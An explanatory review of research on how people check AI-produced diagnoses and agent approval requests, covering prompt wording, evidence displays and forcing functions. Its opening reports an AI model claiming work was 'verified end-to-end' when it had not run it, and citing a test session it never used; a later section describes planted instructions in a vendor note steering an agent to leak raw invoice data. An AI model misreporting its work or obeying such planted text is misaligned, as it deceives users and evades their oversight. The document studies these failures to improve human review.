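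Claude already had the information needed to reject the claim. A second copy of Claude, which was helping with the investigation, had supplied the alert and noted that it fired four minutes before the change. Claude missed the contradiction and passed the claim on. The engineer doubted the claim because that kind of alert seemed wrong for that kind of fault, a judgment that requires knowledge of the service. A reviewer without that knowledge could have caught the error only by comparing the two times.

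The word "verified" in a write-up is not reliable either. In another example, Claude rebuilt a revenue report and told the user it had verified the work "end-to-end". It had run several checks on the code but had never run the report itself, which failed as soon as the user tried it. In a third case, Claude wrote that a new feature for storing passwords and keys could mix up two customers' credentials. The user asked whether there was any proof and learned that Claude had opened a test session to check this but done nothing in it.

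In all three examples, a person exposed the mistake by asking a pointed question or running the program. This doesn't show that people usually catch such mistakes. Errors that nobody challenged would leave fewer traces in the transcripts, so the search was probably less likely to find them.

Mythos 5 did much better in short tests of diligence. It missed only one question in a test of tracing how code worked across several files, and it noticed the planted flaw in every data-analysis task, but it sometimes understated the flaw's importance. In one dataset, two of 42 people had no recorded age, and an existing script counted them as aged zero. The model noted that this skewed the results, but called it a "convention" and kept it. Anthropic describes these tests as toy evaluations and warns that they are less informative about long tasks, where such failures are most likely.

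The next month's results follow the same pattern. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports a perfect score on a revised investigation test, in which confusing evidence could lead a careless model to take a healthy machine out of service. Opus 5 also scored nearly full marks on a test of whether it reads the documentation before running an unfamiliar command. Yet Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. The July card does not repeat the count of everyday uses, so it is unclear whether unverified guesses have become rarer in real work.

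### A correct cause with the wrong evidence

A reviewer short of time may check a conclusion by opening the evidence it cites. Patel and colleagues tested whether those citations can be trusted. They scored each analysis separately on whether it named the right cause and whether it cited at least one line that contained a sign of the fault.

For three of the four faults, the citations passed in every analysis. The fourth fault was a network policy that blocked all outgoing traffic, so the application could no longer look up the addresses of other services. The citations failed in all 25 analyses of this fault. Yet in the 15 analyses in the main comparison, the model named the blocked traffic as the cause 10 times, including all five times it searched the whole cluster. Instead of the policy, it cited an application error, a scheduling event and a line about a container's state, which were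 all symptoms or side issues.

A reviewer who opened those lines would find real error messages that fit many possible faults. A strict reviewer might reject the conclusion as unsupported, which would count as a false alarm, while a lenient one might approve it after confirming only that the application was failing. Either way, the reviewer would have checked something that has little bearing on the cause. The citations could also mislead the person routing the case, because they point to the team that owns the application rather than to whoever manages the network rules.

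The result comes from one small model and one type of fault. The researchers scored answers by searching for fixed phrases, and they broadened those phrases after reading some of the answers, which changed 19 of the 100 scores. ARGUS, which uses a stronger model and had human raters, still showed a milder form of the problem. It named the right cause for all ten faults, but the evidence only partly supported its account of three. Anyone measuring a reviewer's catch rate therefore has to decide in advance whether a correct cause with irrelevant citations counts as correct.

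### What six on-call engineers trusted

The interviews in the ARGUS study are the most direct evidence here of how people receive automated diagnoses. Senja and colleagues showed six engineers a selection of ARGUS's write-ups from the ten test faults. The engineers worked for the company where the researchers developed the tool. They ranged from a newcomer of three months to someone with about 18 years of experience. Some rarely handled incidents, while one handled about 30 a month.

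All six said they used the diagnosis to form their first idea of what was wrong, and all questioned the fixes ARGUS recommended. One said they would fully trust the tool if it left the fixes out, because then "it would only be telling me what is happening, not what to do".

The engineers' habits matched these attitudes. According to the researchers, engineers verify each recommended command before they run it. But one participant skipped a usual check of the cluster and went straight to the Amazon console once ARGUS named a missing image. Another could decide from the write-up whether an out-of-hours alert needed escalating, without opening a laptop, so this triage decision rested on a diagnosis the engineer had not checked.

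ARGUS may have earned this trust. Its diagnoses were right, but its fixes were worse. The raters found seven of the ten sets of fixes specific enough to carry out, one partly so and two not. One of the failures was a command that looked for an image in the wrong registry. On this reading, the engineers were checking the fixes, which most needed checking. They also said that their trust depended on seeing correct output over time, and none claimed to trust the tool unconditionally.

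The other possibility is that people check a diagnosis less than a command, however accurate the diagnosis is. The engineer who would have trusted ARGUS without its fixes gave a reason of this kind, based on what sort of statement a diagnosis is rather than how often ARGUS had been right. A command has an obvious consequence for the person who runs it, while a wrong diagnosis does its damage later, by sending people to the wrong place. A wrong diagnosis can also be hard to spot. The two raters gave full marks to a diagnosis of a crashing container, but an on-call engineer then marked it down because it had missed a reference to a configuration file.

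The study can't show which explanation is right, because ARGUS named the correct cause in every write-up from the test. The engineers had no wrong diagnosis to catch, so their trust isn't evidence of how often they would catch one. A better test would include equal numbers of wrong diagnoses and wrong fixes, make them equally hard to detect, and compare how many of each the engineers caught. If they missed more of the diagnoses, that would support the second explanation. The interviews may also overstate how good the tool is, since the participants were judging something built within their own organisation.

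Patel and colleagues suggest another reason for the doubts about the fixes: if a diagnosis cites the wrong evidence, engineers can't verify the reasoning and so can't trust a repair based on it. But the six engineers didn't doubt the diagnosis, even though this would give them just as much reason to.

ARGUS helped most with unfamiliar systems. Participants estimated that it saved 20 to 30 minutes on faults in a specialised messaging system, compared with two to five minutes on routine ones. The newcomer said one write-up explained a fault in that system well enough to show what to do next, while a senior engineer saw little benefit for alerts they already recognised. The people who gained most from the diagnosis were therefore the least likely to notice if it was wrong.

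## Experiments on the wording of the question

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned some reviewers to confirm a cause and others to answer a triage question about the same cases. The closest in setting is *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025), in which 167 security analysts each triaged 25 emails from a set that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group saw the emails in random order. A second saw them in an order based on an AI agent's verdicts, with each verdict and a brief reason on the screen. A third saw them in the same order as the second, but with no sign that AI was involved. All three groups had the same task, so the trial can measure the effect of adding an AI verdict but not of changing the question.

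Two papers from late 2026 also do not make the comparison. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed engineers who review code, using the same questions for changes written by people and changes written by AI. The questions about human-written changes always came first, and the paper does not claim that AI authorship caused the differences in the answers. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) proposes that scientists stop at set points to question AI-assisted work before they build on it. It calls for a controlled study with planted flaws, comparing these pauses with a generic checklist and with a delay of equal length. The delay condition matters for any test of wording because a harder question also slows the reviewer down, and the extra time might explain any effect.

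Each experiment below varied one part of the request: the form of an explanation, the name attached to a result, its tone, or what the reviewer had to write.

### Explanations phrased as questions

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, asked 204 people to judge whether short arguments on socially divisive topics were logically valid. (The project page, MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, says 210.) Some participants had no help, some read an ordinary causal explanation from an AI system that was always correct, and others read the same kind of information in the form of a question.

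Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, a page of advice for designers, reproduces one of the items. The argument in it is that government action cannot bring about equality of opportunity, and the evidence given is the repeal of a British equality bill. The AI's question is whether the failure of one bill means that no other government action could succeed. *Questions* (2025), a related paper by Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues on their taxonomy, gives a medical equivalent. An ordinary explanation would attribute the diagnosis to a symptom, while the question would be whether a patient with that symptom necessarily has the condition.

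People who read the questions were better at recognising flawed arguments than people in either of the other groups. They were also keener to check the information against other sources. The paper's abstract and the project page report the gain in accuracy only for invalid arguments, and neither gives a percentage for either kind. Without a result for valid arguments, the false alarm rate is unknown, so people who read the questions may have judged arguments more accurately or may have been more ready to find fault. Their wish to check more is consistent with both explanations.

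The questions in this experiment also contained a strong hint. Asking whether one failed bill rules out every other policy points to the gap in the argument, and the system could generate that question because it had assessed the argument correctly. On a sign-off screen, the software that reached a wrong conclusion would have to generate the question, usually without having identified its error. A designer could instead use a fixed question, such as "If the failures followed the release, does it follow that the release caused them?" But that question would also appear beside correct conclusions, where it might cause false alarms. It also assumes that the failures followed the release, which is the mistake in the checkout example. "When did the first alert fire?" would help the engineer more, because answering it requires finding the 13:58 timestamp.

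Later work has added more proposals than tests. Fischer and colleagues offer a taxonomy from which designers can build questions for reflection, but do not test whether those questions help. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) tested explanations rather than questions, with people deciding whether to agree with an AI system about a claim. The kind of explanation made no detectable difference to how often people followed wrong advice (p = .307), although the researchers had expected explanations of the AI's uncertainty to help most. Participants also reported using the explanations less often when the AI was wrong (48.1%) than when it was right (55.5%).

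Comments from participants suggested that the explanations did not differ in the ways the researchers had intended, which may account for that null result. The result is still a reason not to expect much from rephrasing alone. Microsoft recommends questions like those Danry and colleagues used, but warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and advises designers to test them with a system's actual users.

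### Agreement as the easy answer

Survey researchers have spent much longer studying a related problem called acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement or answer yes regardless of its content. *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options* (Saris, Revilla and colleagues, 2010) cites more than five decades of research documenting this bias in agree/disagree questions.

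The usual replacement for an agree/disagree question is an item-specific question, whose answer options describe the matter being asked about. Instead of asking people whether they agree with "I am satisfied with my doctor", a survey would ask how satisfied they are, from "not at all" to "extremely". In the 2010 experiments, agree/disagree questions produced lower-quality answers than comparable item-specific questions. Sociometric Research Foundation's *The Choice of Response Scales*, which summarises these experiments and a later set, reports the same pattern in most of the countries involved. It also reports that agree/disagree scales with more categories did no better than the common five-point scale, so a designer is unlikely to solve the problem by replacing an "Approve" button with a five-point approval scale.

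An Approve button under a claim is in effect an agree/disagree question with two answers. An engineer who acquiesces under Prompt A approves the conclusion, whether it is right or wrong, so the catch rate and the false alarm rate both fall. Prompt B has the same weakness in the other direction. "Does this need the database team?" is also a yes-or-no question, and an engineer inclined to say yes will send that team cases it didn't need to see. Item-specific versions of the two prompts might be:

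- "What most likely caused the failures?" The 14:02 release / A database fault / The payment provider / Something else / Cannot tell from what is shown
- "Who should look at this next?" The database team / The payments team / Nobody / Cannot tell from what is shown

In both versions, no answer amounts to simply going along with the prompt. The first also avoids presenting the release as the established cause.

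The survey evidence supports this change only indirectly. Survey questions are mostly about attitudes and opinions, which respondents know better than anyone else and don't need to look up. A reviewer, by contrast, can be wrong about a cause and may have to answer for the mistake later. Nobody seems to have measured how strongly engineers or analysts acquiesce when they approve automated findings, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

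### Who produced the result

A prompt usually names the source of a result, and the name can affect what people do with the result. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with five answers, already marked correct or incorrect, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. For some teachers the exercise had four correct answers and deserved 8, so the grade was too harsh. For the others it had one correct answer and deserved 2, so the grade was too lenient. The grade was randomly attributed to a colleague or to an AI system, and each teacher then gave the grade they thought the exercise deserved.

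The table gives the average distance between the teachers' grades and the correct grade. A teacher who left the grade at 5 would have been off by three points.

| Proposed grade | Attributed to a colleague | Attributed to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.39 | 1.59 |
| Too lenient | 1.94 | 1.82 |

With a harsh grade, teachers stayed further from the right answer when they believed that AI, rather than a human, had produced the grade. After adjusting for the teachers' subject, county and other characteristics, Goulas and colleagues estimate the difference at 0.30 points, or 22% of the distance from the right answer under the human label. With a lenient grade, the difference between the labels was small enough to be due to chance. Under both labels, teachers ended up further from the right answer with lenient grades than with harsh ones.

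The experiment tested teachers' willingness to overrule a score more than their ability to find a mistake, because they could work out the grade just by counting the correct answers. It also could not measure a false alarm rate, since no teacher saw a correct grade. The AI label may have made teachers less willing to change any harsh score, including accurate ones.

Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the effect to a belief that the harsh AI grader was competent. This explanation is less convincing, because the researchers asked about competence only after the teachers had given their grades, and the teachers rated the human grader as more able than the AI in both the harsh and the lenient scenario. The label effect was clearest among teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, but the comparisons between groups are uncertain. Even so, an organisation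 should not assume that its most technically confident staff will be its most critical reviewers.

### How sure the result sounds

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) varied both the tone and the soundness of an AI system's reasoning. Each of 800 online workers saw one picture with a short social scenario, the AI's step-by-step reasoning about whether the behaviour was acceptable, and its verdict. The researchers either left the reasoning intact or planted one kind of error in it, then made the wording hedged ("might", "perhaps"), neutral or confident ("definitely", "clear"). Participants reported whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, how far they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

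| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error | Agreement (1 to 7) | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Most people missed the omissions. With the 15.5% as the false alarm rate, d′ is about 0.75 for missing steps and 1.5 for contradictions. Park and colleagues suggest that some readers may have filled in a missing step because it seemed too obvious to state. The question may also have contributed, since asking whether reasoning contains an error directs attention to what is written. This is a concern for automated diagnoses, which can also go wrong by leaving something out.

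More confident wording led people to report fewer errors. They reported an error in 50.4% of hedged explanations, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones, while their agreement and trust barely changed. Park and colleagues describe this as a drop in error detection. But people reported errors in about 58% of explanations on average across the three flawed kinds of reasoning, so the lower figures evidently cover all explanations, including those with intact reasoning. Confident wording may therefore have made people less willing to object to any explanation, sound or flawed, without making them worse at telling the two apart.

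Confidence could also reduce discernment by discouraging people from checking. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found in an online fact-checking experiment that people put in less effort when the AI's predictions were confident, though on the whole they gave its predictions too little weight. A designer can easily remove words such as "clearly" and "definitely" from a generated diagnosis. Hedging every diagnosis to the same degree would be less useful, because reviewers could not tell which ones most needed checking.

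The wording of a request also affects how many errors AI reviewers find. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) planted 145 errors in 55 machine-learning papers and had two openly available models review them. An instruction to cross-check the papers' numbers, claims and figures raised the share of errors found from 12.1% to 22.2%. When Park and colleagues gave AI models a list of possible kinds of error, detection of missing steps rose from 31% to 79%, while false alarms stayed at 20%. A prompt that targeted missing steps raised detection to 90%, but false alarms rose to 50%. These results suggest wordings to try on people, but we can't use them to predict how people will respond. A model processes the instruction afresh with every case, while a person may skim it, stop noticing it after several cases or decide that checking isn't worth the time. People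 also know things about a service that are not on the screen. The results don't transfer well even between models. With text alone and no special instruction, one of Alharbi's two models found 36% of the planted contradictions between numbers and the other found 1%.

### Where a doubt goes

A reviewer can notice a problem without the organisation learning of it. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) studied this in *EduPanel*, using an AI that scores teaching videos. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing, without seeing the AI's scores. They then saw the AI's score and reasons for each quality, rated their agreement from 1 to 5, and could change their own score. The analysis covers 26 AI scores that the researchers had replaced with wrong ones, each at least two points from the original. The participants had been told to verify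 the AI's output but didn't know that any errors were deliberate.

If an agreement rating of 1 or 2 counts as a rejection, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors and had a false alarm rate of 10%. They caught 55% of errors that were four points out but only 29% of those that were two points out. They also caught more of the scores that were too generous (51%) than of those that were too harsh (40%), though only nine planted scores were too generous. Goulas and colleagues similarly found that people were less critical of harsh scores from an AI than of the same scores from a colleague, but *EduPanel* had no human label for comparison.

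The experts rarely changed their own scores, doing so 21% of the time when shown a planted error and 17% of the time when shown a correct AI score. Dong, Lin and Lee conclude that experts often recognise a problem without acting on it. A simpler explanation for much of this is that an expert who thinks the AI's score is wrong has no reason to change their own.

The comparison still shows that a form can miss experts' useful doubts, depending on which response it records. The agreement ratings give a d′ of about 1.1. If the form had recorded only changed scores, and someone had treated each change as a sign of doubt about the AI, the same experts looking at the same cases would have had a d′ of about 0.15, barely better than guessing.

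If reviewers are asked only whether to roll back a release, the sign-off doesn't record any doubt they have about the diagnosis. Recording that doubt requires a separate question about the cause. The answer must also have a consequence, such as keeping the investigation open, if the doubt is to affect what happens next.

A rating can hide uncertainty as well as disagreement. One of the videos placed DNA replication at the wrong stage of cell division. The AI judge detected the error, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct in their first scores. One expert commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. "Cannot tell" would have been the accurate answer, but anyone reading only the scores would have assumed that this expert had checked the point and found it correct.

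### Asking for a reason

*Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that changing what reviewers are asked can improve their judgement. Students on a university data science course wrote a short proposal and received eight AI suggestions for improving it. Four suggestions were sound and four had planted flaws: a made-up or misapplied theory with fictitious references, an irrelevant data source, an illogical reading of possible results and an unsuitable structure. The researchers randomly assigned 65 students to accept or reject each suggestion, and 64 to do the same and write a brief reason for each decision.

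Students who had to give reasons rejected 59% of the flawed suggestions (the catch rate), compared with 35% in the other group. They also rejected 14% of the sound ones (the false alarm rate), compared with 19%, a difference that could be chance. Calculated from these averages, d′ was about 1.3 for the students who gave reasons and 0.5 for the others, so those who gave reasons were evidently better at telling good suggestions from bad ones, not just more suspicious.

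Students often gave poor reasons. They justified accepting flawed suggestions with remarks such as "it's reasonable" and "extra evidence always nice". Some rejected every flawed suggestion with the same words, "Not really necessary", which don't identify any flaw. A recorded reason is therefore weak evidence that the reviewer understood the problem, even if having to write it improved the decision.

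Extra time may explain part of the improvement. Among students who didn't accept everything, the median time spent deciding was 297 seconds with written reasons and 121 seconds without. A comparison group with an enforced delay, like the one proposed in *The Socratic PAUSE*, would help separate the effect of writing from that of slowing down. The setting also differs from a sign-off. The students were judging advice about their own work and could reasonably reject a sound suggestion that didn't suit them. A tired engineer with forty alerts to clear may give even less substantial reasons.

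A warning did not make reviewers reliable in either of the last two studies. The students in both groups saw a note that AI-generated content can include mistakes, yet those who didn't have to give reasons accepted most of the flawed suggestions. The video experts were told to "verify, don't copy" and missed more than half of the planted errors. Neither study had a group without a warning, so the warnings may have helped somewhat. Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers in the grading experiment, argues in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that people need to hear that AI can be wrong and also see how and when their own judgement is likely to fail.

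Requiring extra work for only one answer can also backfire. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check AI suggestions for carbon dioxide figures taken from tables in company reports. Some participants had to supply the right figure if they rejected a suggestion. This requirement made people more likely to accept wrong suggestions, and paying a bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. The students in the writing experiment couldn't avoid the extra work by choosing one answer, because they had to give a reason whether they accepted or rejected.

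A prompt repeats the arrangement that Beck and colleagues found harmful if it offers one-click approval but requires anyone who rejects a diagnosis to give the true cause. Giving the cause is also harder than copying a figure from a table, because an engineer can know that a release at 14:02 didn't cause an alert at 13:58 without knowing what did. Asking for a short reason with every answer, and leaving the correct cause optional as Datadog does, would let the engineer report what they know.

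## Experiments on the evidence shown beside the question

Rewording the question can make reviewers more suspicious of a diagnosis, but it can't give them evidence, such as an alert that fired at 13:58. The experiments below instead change the evidence shown beside the question or when the system's answer appears.

### A request that looks harmless

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies the approvals that AI agents ask for before they send email, share files or buy things for someone. In its main example, a user tells an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only summary totals to the external auditor. Instructions planted in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor.

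Nothing in that request looks wrong, since the agent is allowed to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary. To catch the problem, a reviewer has to know what went into the file and what the user ruled out.

The researchers assigned 80 unpaid volunteers to four versions of the approval prompt, 20 to each. Each volunteer approved or denied 12 requests, of which six were harmless and six broke the user's restrictions, for a total of 960 decisions. The four versions were:

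- a plain prompt, with a short description of the action;
- a detailed prompt, which added the exact tool, file and recipient;
- a chronological log, which added the user's original instructions and a list of everything the agent had done, in time order;
- an organised display, which held the same facts as the log in a different arrangement.

The organised display quotes the user's restriction word for word and shows the file's history next to the pending action. A short statement above the buttons connects the file's history to the action: the file came from raw invoice rows, and approval would send it to the auditor. Reviewers can open the log entries that support the statement.

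| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | d′ | c | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.26 | 0.75 | 16.3 s |
| Detailed | 43.3% | 90.0% | 1.45 | 0.56 | 23.4 s |
| Chronological log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 1.60 | 0.35 | 38.6 s |
| Organised display | 24.2% | 85.8% | 1.77 | 0.19 | 33.2 s |

The values of d′ and c, which the paper does not report, were calculated by applying the standard formulas to each group's pooled decisions. Denying an unsafe request counted as a hit, and denying a harmless one counted as a false alarm.

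Most of the fall in unsafe approvals came from giving reviewers more facts. The effect of organisation alone is the difference between the last two rows, where reviewers approved 39 and 29 of 120 unsafe requests. After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimated this difference at −7.9 percentage points (95% interval −19.7 to 3.8). The display probably helped, but the data are also compatible with no effect or a slightly harmful one. Reviewers understood the situation somewhat better with the display than with the log (81.7% against 76.7% on comprehension questions), but that difference is uncertain too.

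### Better judgement or more refusals

With each step from the plain prompt to the organised display, reviewers became better at telling unsafe requests from harmless ones and also more willing to refuse. Reviewers with the organised display caught 76% of unsafe requests and refused 14% of harmless ones. If reviewers with the plain prompt had become equally willing to refuse but kept their d′ of 1.26, they would have done worse on both counts, catching about 67% of unsafe requests and refusing about 21% of harmless ones.

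The evidence for greater readiness is stronger than the evidence for greater discernment. From the first prompt to the last, c fell by 0.57, with a margin of error of about 0.27 if all 960 decisions were independent. On the same assumption, d′ rose by 0.52, with a margin of about 0.54, so chance could account for the rise. The true margins are probably wider, because each person made 12 decisions. From the log to the organised display, d′ rose by only 0.17.

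Reviewers took about twice as long with the organised display as with the plain prompt and found it more demanding, so some of the improvement may have come from slowing down. But that can't explain the display's apparent advantage over the log, because reviewers were about five seconds faster with the display.

Hossain and colleagues designed the display for violations that a reviewer can recognise only from earlier steps, like the one in the invoice example. Unsafe approvals of these violations fell from 29 of 80 with the log to 22 of 80 with the display. But they fell almost as much for violations visible in the request itself, from 10 of 40 to 7 of 40. If that pattern is real, part of the benefit may come from the prominent reminder of the user's restriction rather than from the assembled history. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, there were 7 unsafe approvals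 out of 30 with each version. The researchers suggest that a single statement may be too compressed to convey such a chain.

The study has other weaknesses. The researchers did not register their analysis in advance, and the paper does not say whether they assigned people to prompts at random. Half of the requests were unsafe, far more than most workplaces would see. Someone who meets one bad request in a thousand may stop reading the display.

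### An effect without a verdict

The statement on the organised display describes what the action would do but does not label it a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare the effect with the user's restriction. Hossain and colleagues left out a verdict partly to keep the comparison with the log fair, since it would have given one group extra information.

A prompt for the checkout incident could follow the same pattern. Instead of "Root cause: the 14:02 release", it could show two facts side by side: the first alert fired at 13:58, and the release began at 14:02. The engineer would not have to search for the decisive comparison, but would still have to draw the conclusion.

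The pattern doesn't apply to the causal conclusion itself. In the study, trusted software recorded every file the agent read or wrote, so "this file came from raw invoice rows" was a recorded fact. No log records what caused an outage, so a diagnosis has to be inferred, and showing it where reviewers expect recorded facts could make it look more certain than it is.

Every statement the volunteers saw was correct, but in practice software has to find the relevant history and can miss some of it. When the researchers tested their monitoring software on 120 unsafe actions, it flagged 107, missed seven and marked the other six as lacking enough evidence to judge. A reviewer who relies on the display could approve all seven missed actions with more confidence than someone who had only the plain prompt. Hossain and colleagues say the next study should include wrong and incomplete summaries and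 measure how many of them reviewers catch.

Some checks don't need a reviewer. The researchers also let the monitoring software block actions without asking anyone. One agent then carried out unsafe actions in 6 of 120 test runs, down from 52, and the other in 7, down from 58. Each agent completed four fewer harmless tasks. Hossain and colleagues suggest leaving the clear cases to software and sending people the ones where evidence is missing, with a note saying what is missing. Software could likewise compare a release time with the time of the first alert before it shows an engineer any diagnosis.

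### Checking one requirement at a time

Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, tested a different way of arranging evidence, in which each part of a decision has its own answer and source. A default judgment is a ruling for the party that sued when the other party never responds. At the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, legal staff spend about four minutes on each request for a default judgment from companies that buy unpaid debts, and must verify more than a dozen requirements in that time. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented it, 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and 32% had errors that the company should have corrected before judgment was granted.

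In the experiment, 66 law students each reviewed 12 cases, with a limit of ten minutes per case. They all used the same list of seven requirements, split into smaller parts, and marked each part as satisfied or not. One requirement is that the company sued within four years of the last payment. Half of the reviews came from students who were randomly assigned an AI assistant, which gave its own answer for each part, a short explanation, and quotations linked to the relevant pages of the case file.

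Students with the assistant judged about 94% of requirements correctly, compared with 88% for the others, a difference of 5.3 percentage points (6.0% in relative terms). Students with the assistant also spent 25.9% less time on each requirement.

The gain came mainly from fewer false alarms. Students with the assistant rejected 9 of 11 cases with defects serious enough to rule out judgment, compared with 8 of 11 for students without it. Among cases without such defects, wrongful rejections fell from 18% to 9%. The catch rate rose clearly for only one kind of error, where the company asked for more than it had claimed in its original complaint. Students caught 94% of these 18 defects with the assistant and 61% without it, while false alarms went from about 7% to 9%.

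These results support splitting a conclusion into parts that a reviewer can check, but they don't isolate the effect of splitting, because both groups had the same checklist. The experiment measured the effect of adding AI answers and quotations to that checklist. Measuring the effect of splitting would require one group to answer a single question, such as whether to grant the judgment, with the same quotations in front of them.

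The evidence about the checklist is indirect. The students without the assistant rejected more defective cases than the court had. Worledge and colleagues suggest that the checklist may have helped, since the court's standard procedure has no such list. But the students also had more than twice as long per case and had just finished an 80-minute training session.

Mistaken objections to separate requirements added up, as probability theory predicts. Students without the assistant judged each requirement correctly 78% to 97% of the time, yet they wrongly rejected 31% of the cases that had no minor defects. With the assistant, they wrongly rejected 18%.

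The assistant helped most where students had to search many pages for a particular fact. Errors fell by 62% for the outstanding balance, 47% for the last payment and 48% for the debtor's address. Checking a quoted date is much quicker than finding it in 55 pages of filings. Citations can help in the same way with some parts of a causal conclusion, such as the time of the first alert. But no quotation from a log can show that nothing else caused the outage, so citations may help least with the claim that most needs checking.

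Students who reviewed the assistant's answers caught most of its mistakes, but they accepted some that unassisted students had avoided. On six of the seven requirements, they were slightly more accurate than the assistant alone. This suggests that they weren't simply copying its answers, although the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

### Green check marks

A checklist can also reassure people about a wrong answer. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, an AI agent that answers questions by browsing the web. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

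The first study showed how easily people miss a gap in the evidence. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. In six runs the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it instead. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of the three found the right answer.

In the second study, the researchers tried three summaries of the agent's work. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers as wrong with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written summary linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each format was used with different tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive. Many participants wrote that they accepted wrong answers because the agent's process looked reasonable or logical. Often it was, but the agent had made a mistake in carrying out one of the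 steps. An engineer makes a similar judgement about a diagnosis when they find it plausible that a release could break the checkout.

In the third study, a controlled comparison, participants judged four answers with the agent's ordinary step-by-step record and four with a new display, which added a list of requirements and assumptions, each linked to its evidence. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants were right in 35 of 48 judgements with the ordinary record and 37 of 48 with the new display.

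The paper's detailed figures imply that the catch rate did not change. Participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each version, and the two extra correct judgements came from two fewer false alarms. Catching an error took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 without it, though this difference could be due to chance. When participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 without it. The interval for that increase only just excludes zero.

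The display marked each requirement with a green check mark if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, and a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. The marks followed the agent's own account, so reviewers saw a green check mark even when the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as met. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the marks may have contributed to the false confidence, but they did not test the display without them.

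A green check mark is a verdict from the system under review, whereas the statement above the buttons in the approval study came from an independent record and gave no verdict. For a diagnosis, a row of check marks beside "timeline", "mechanism" and "alternatives ruled out" would repeat the tool's own conclusion without adding evidence.

Participants valued the list of assumptions, and they wanted to know what the agent had looked for but not found. One said they could check particular facts but not whether the search had been complete. A diagnostic tool could also report such gaps, such as having no access to the database's own logs. A reviewer who knows this has a good reason to answer "cannot tell" or to call the database team.

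Reviewers may not notice on their own that the evidence falls short. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports on 36 people who oversaw AI agents on several tasks. The participants ran tests and inspected the output, so an activity log would have made them look conscientious in every case. But they never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they did produce. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, although the share of defects they found varied widely.

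### Answering before seeing the system's answer

If a visible conclusion steers the reviewer's search, hiding it until the reviewer has formed a view may help. Researchers call designs like this cognitive forcing functions, because they interrupt quick, habitual judgement and push the person to think it through. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists, pauses before a diagnosis and a rule that the doctor must consider an alternative first.

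In the best-known test, *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos showed 199 online workers pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one. A simulated AI offered suggestions with explanations, and in a quarter of cases it suggested replacing the wrong ingredient. Some participants saw the suggestion immediately. Three forcing designs delayed it by making participants click to see it, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer first and then decide whether to change it.

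When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion immediately chose the same wrong ingredient 64% of the time. With the forcing designs, this fell to 48%, and the share who chose the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27%. But people without AI chose correctly 49% of the time on the same questions, so the forcing designs undid only part of the harm.

Across all questions, including those where the AI was right, participants identified the right ingredient 57% of the time with the forcing designs and 56% without them. Given how often the AI was wrong, these averages imply that people did roughly five points worse with the forcing designs when the AI was right. The designs helped people catch more of the AI's errors, but apparently also led them to ignore or never open some good advice.

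The researchers found no significant differences among the three designs, so the experiment provides no evidence that answering first is better than the other two. A forced 30-second wait may help as much as recording an answer first. Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and they generally liked and trusted an interface less when it helped them do better on questions the AI got wrong. The benefit may also depend on whether a person enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, only people who do enjoy it improved significantly on the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, though both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the right ingredient to remove.

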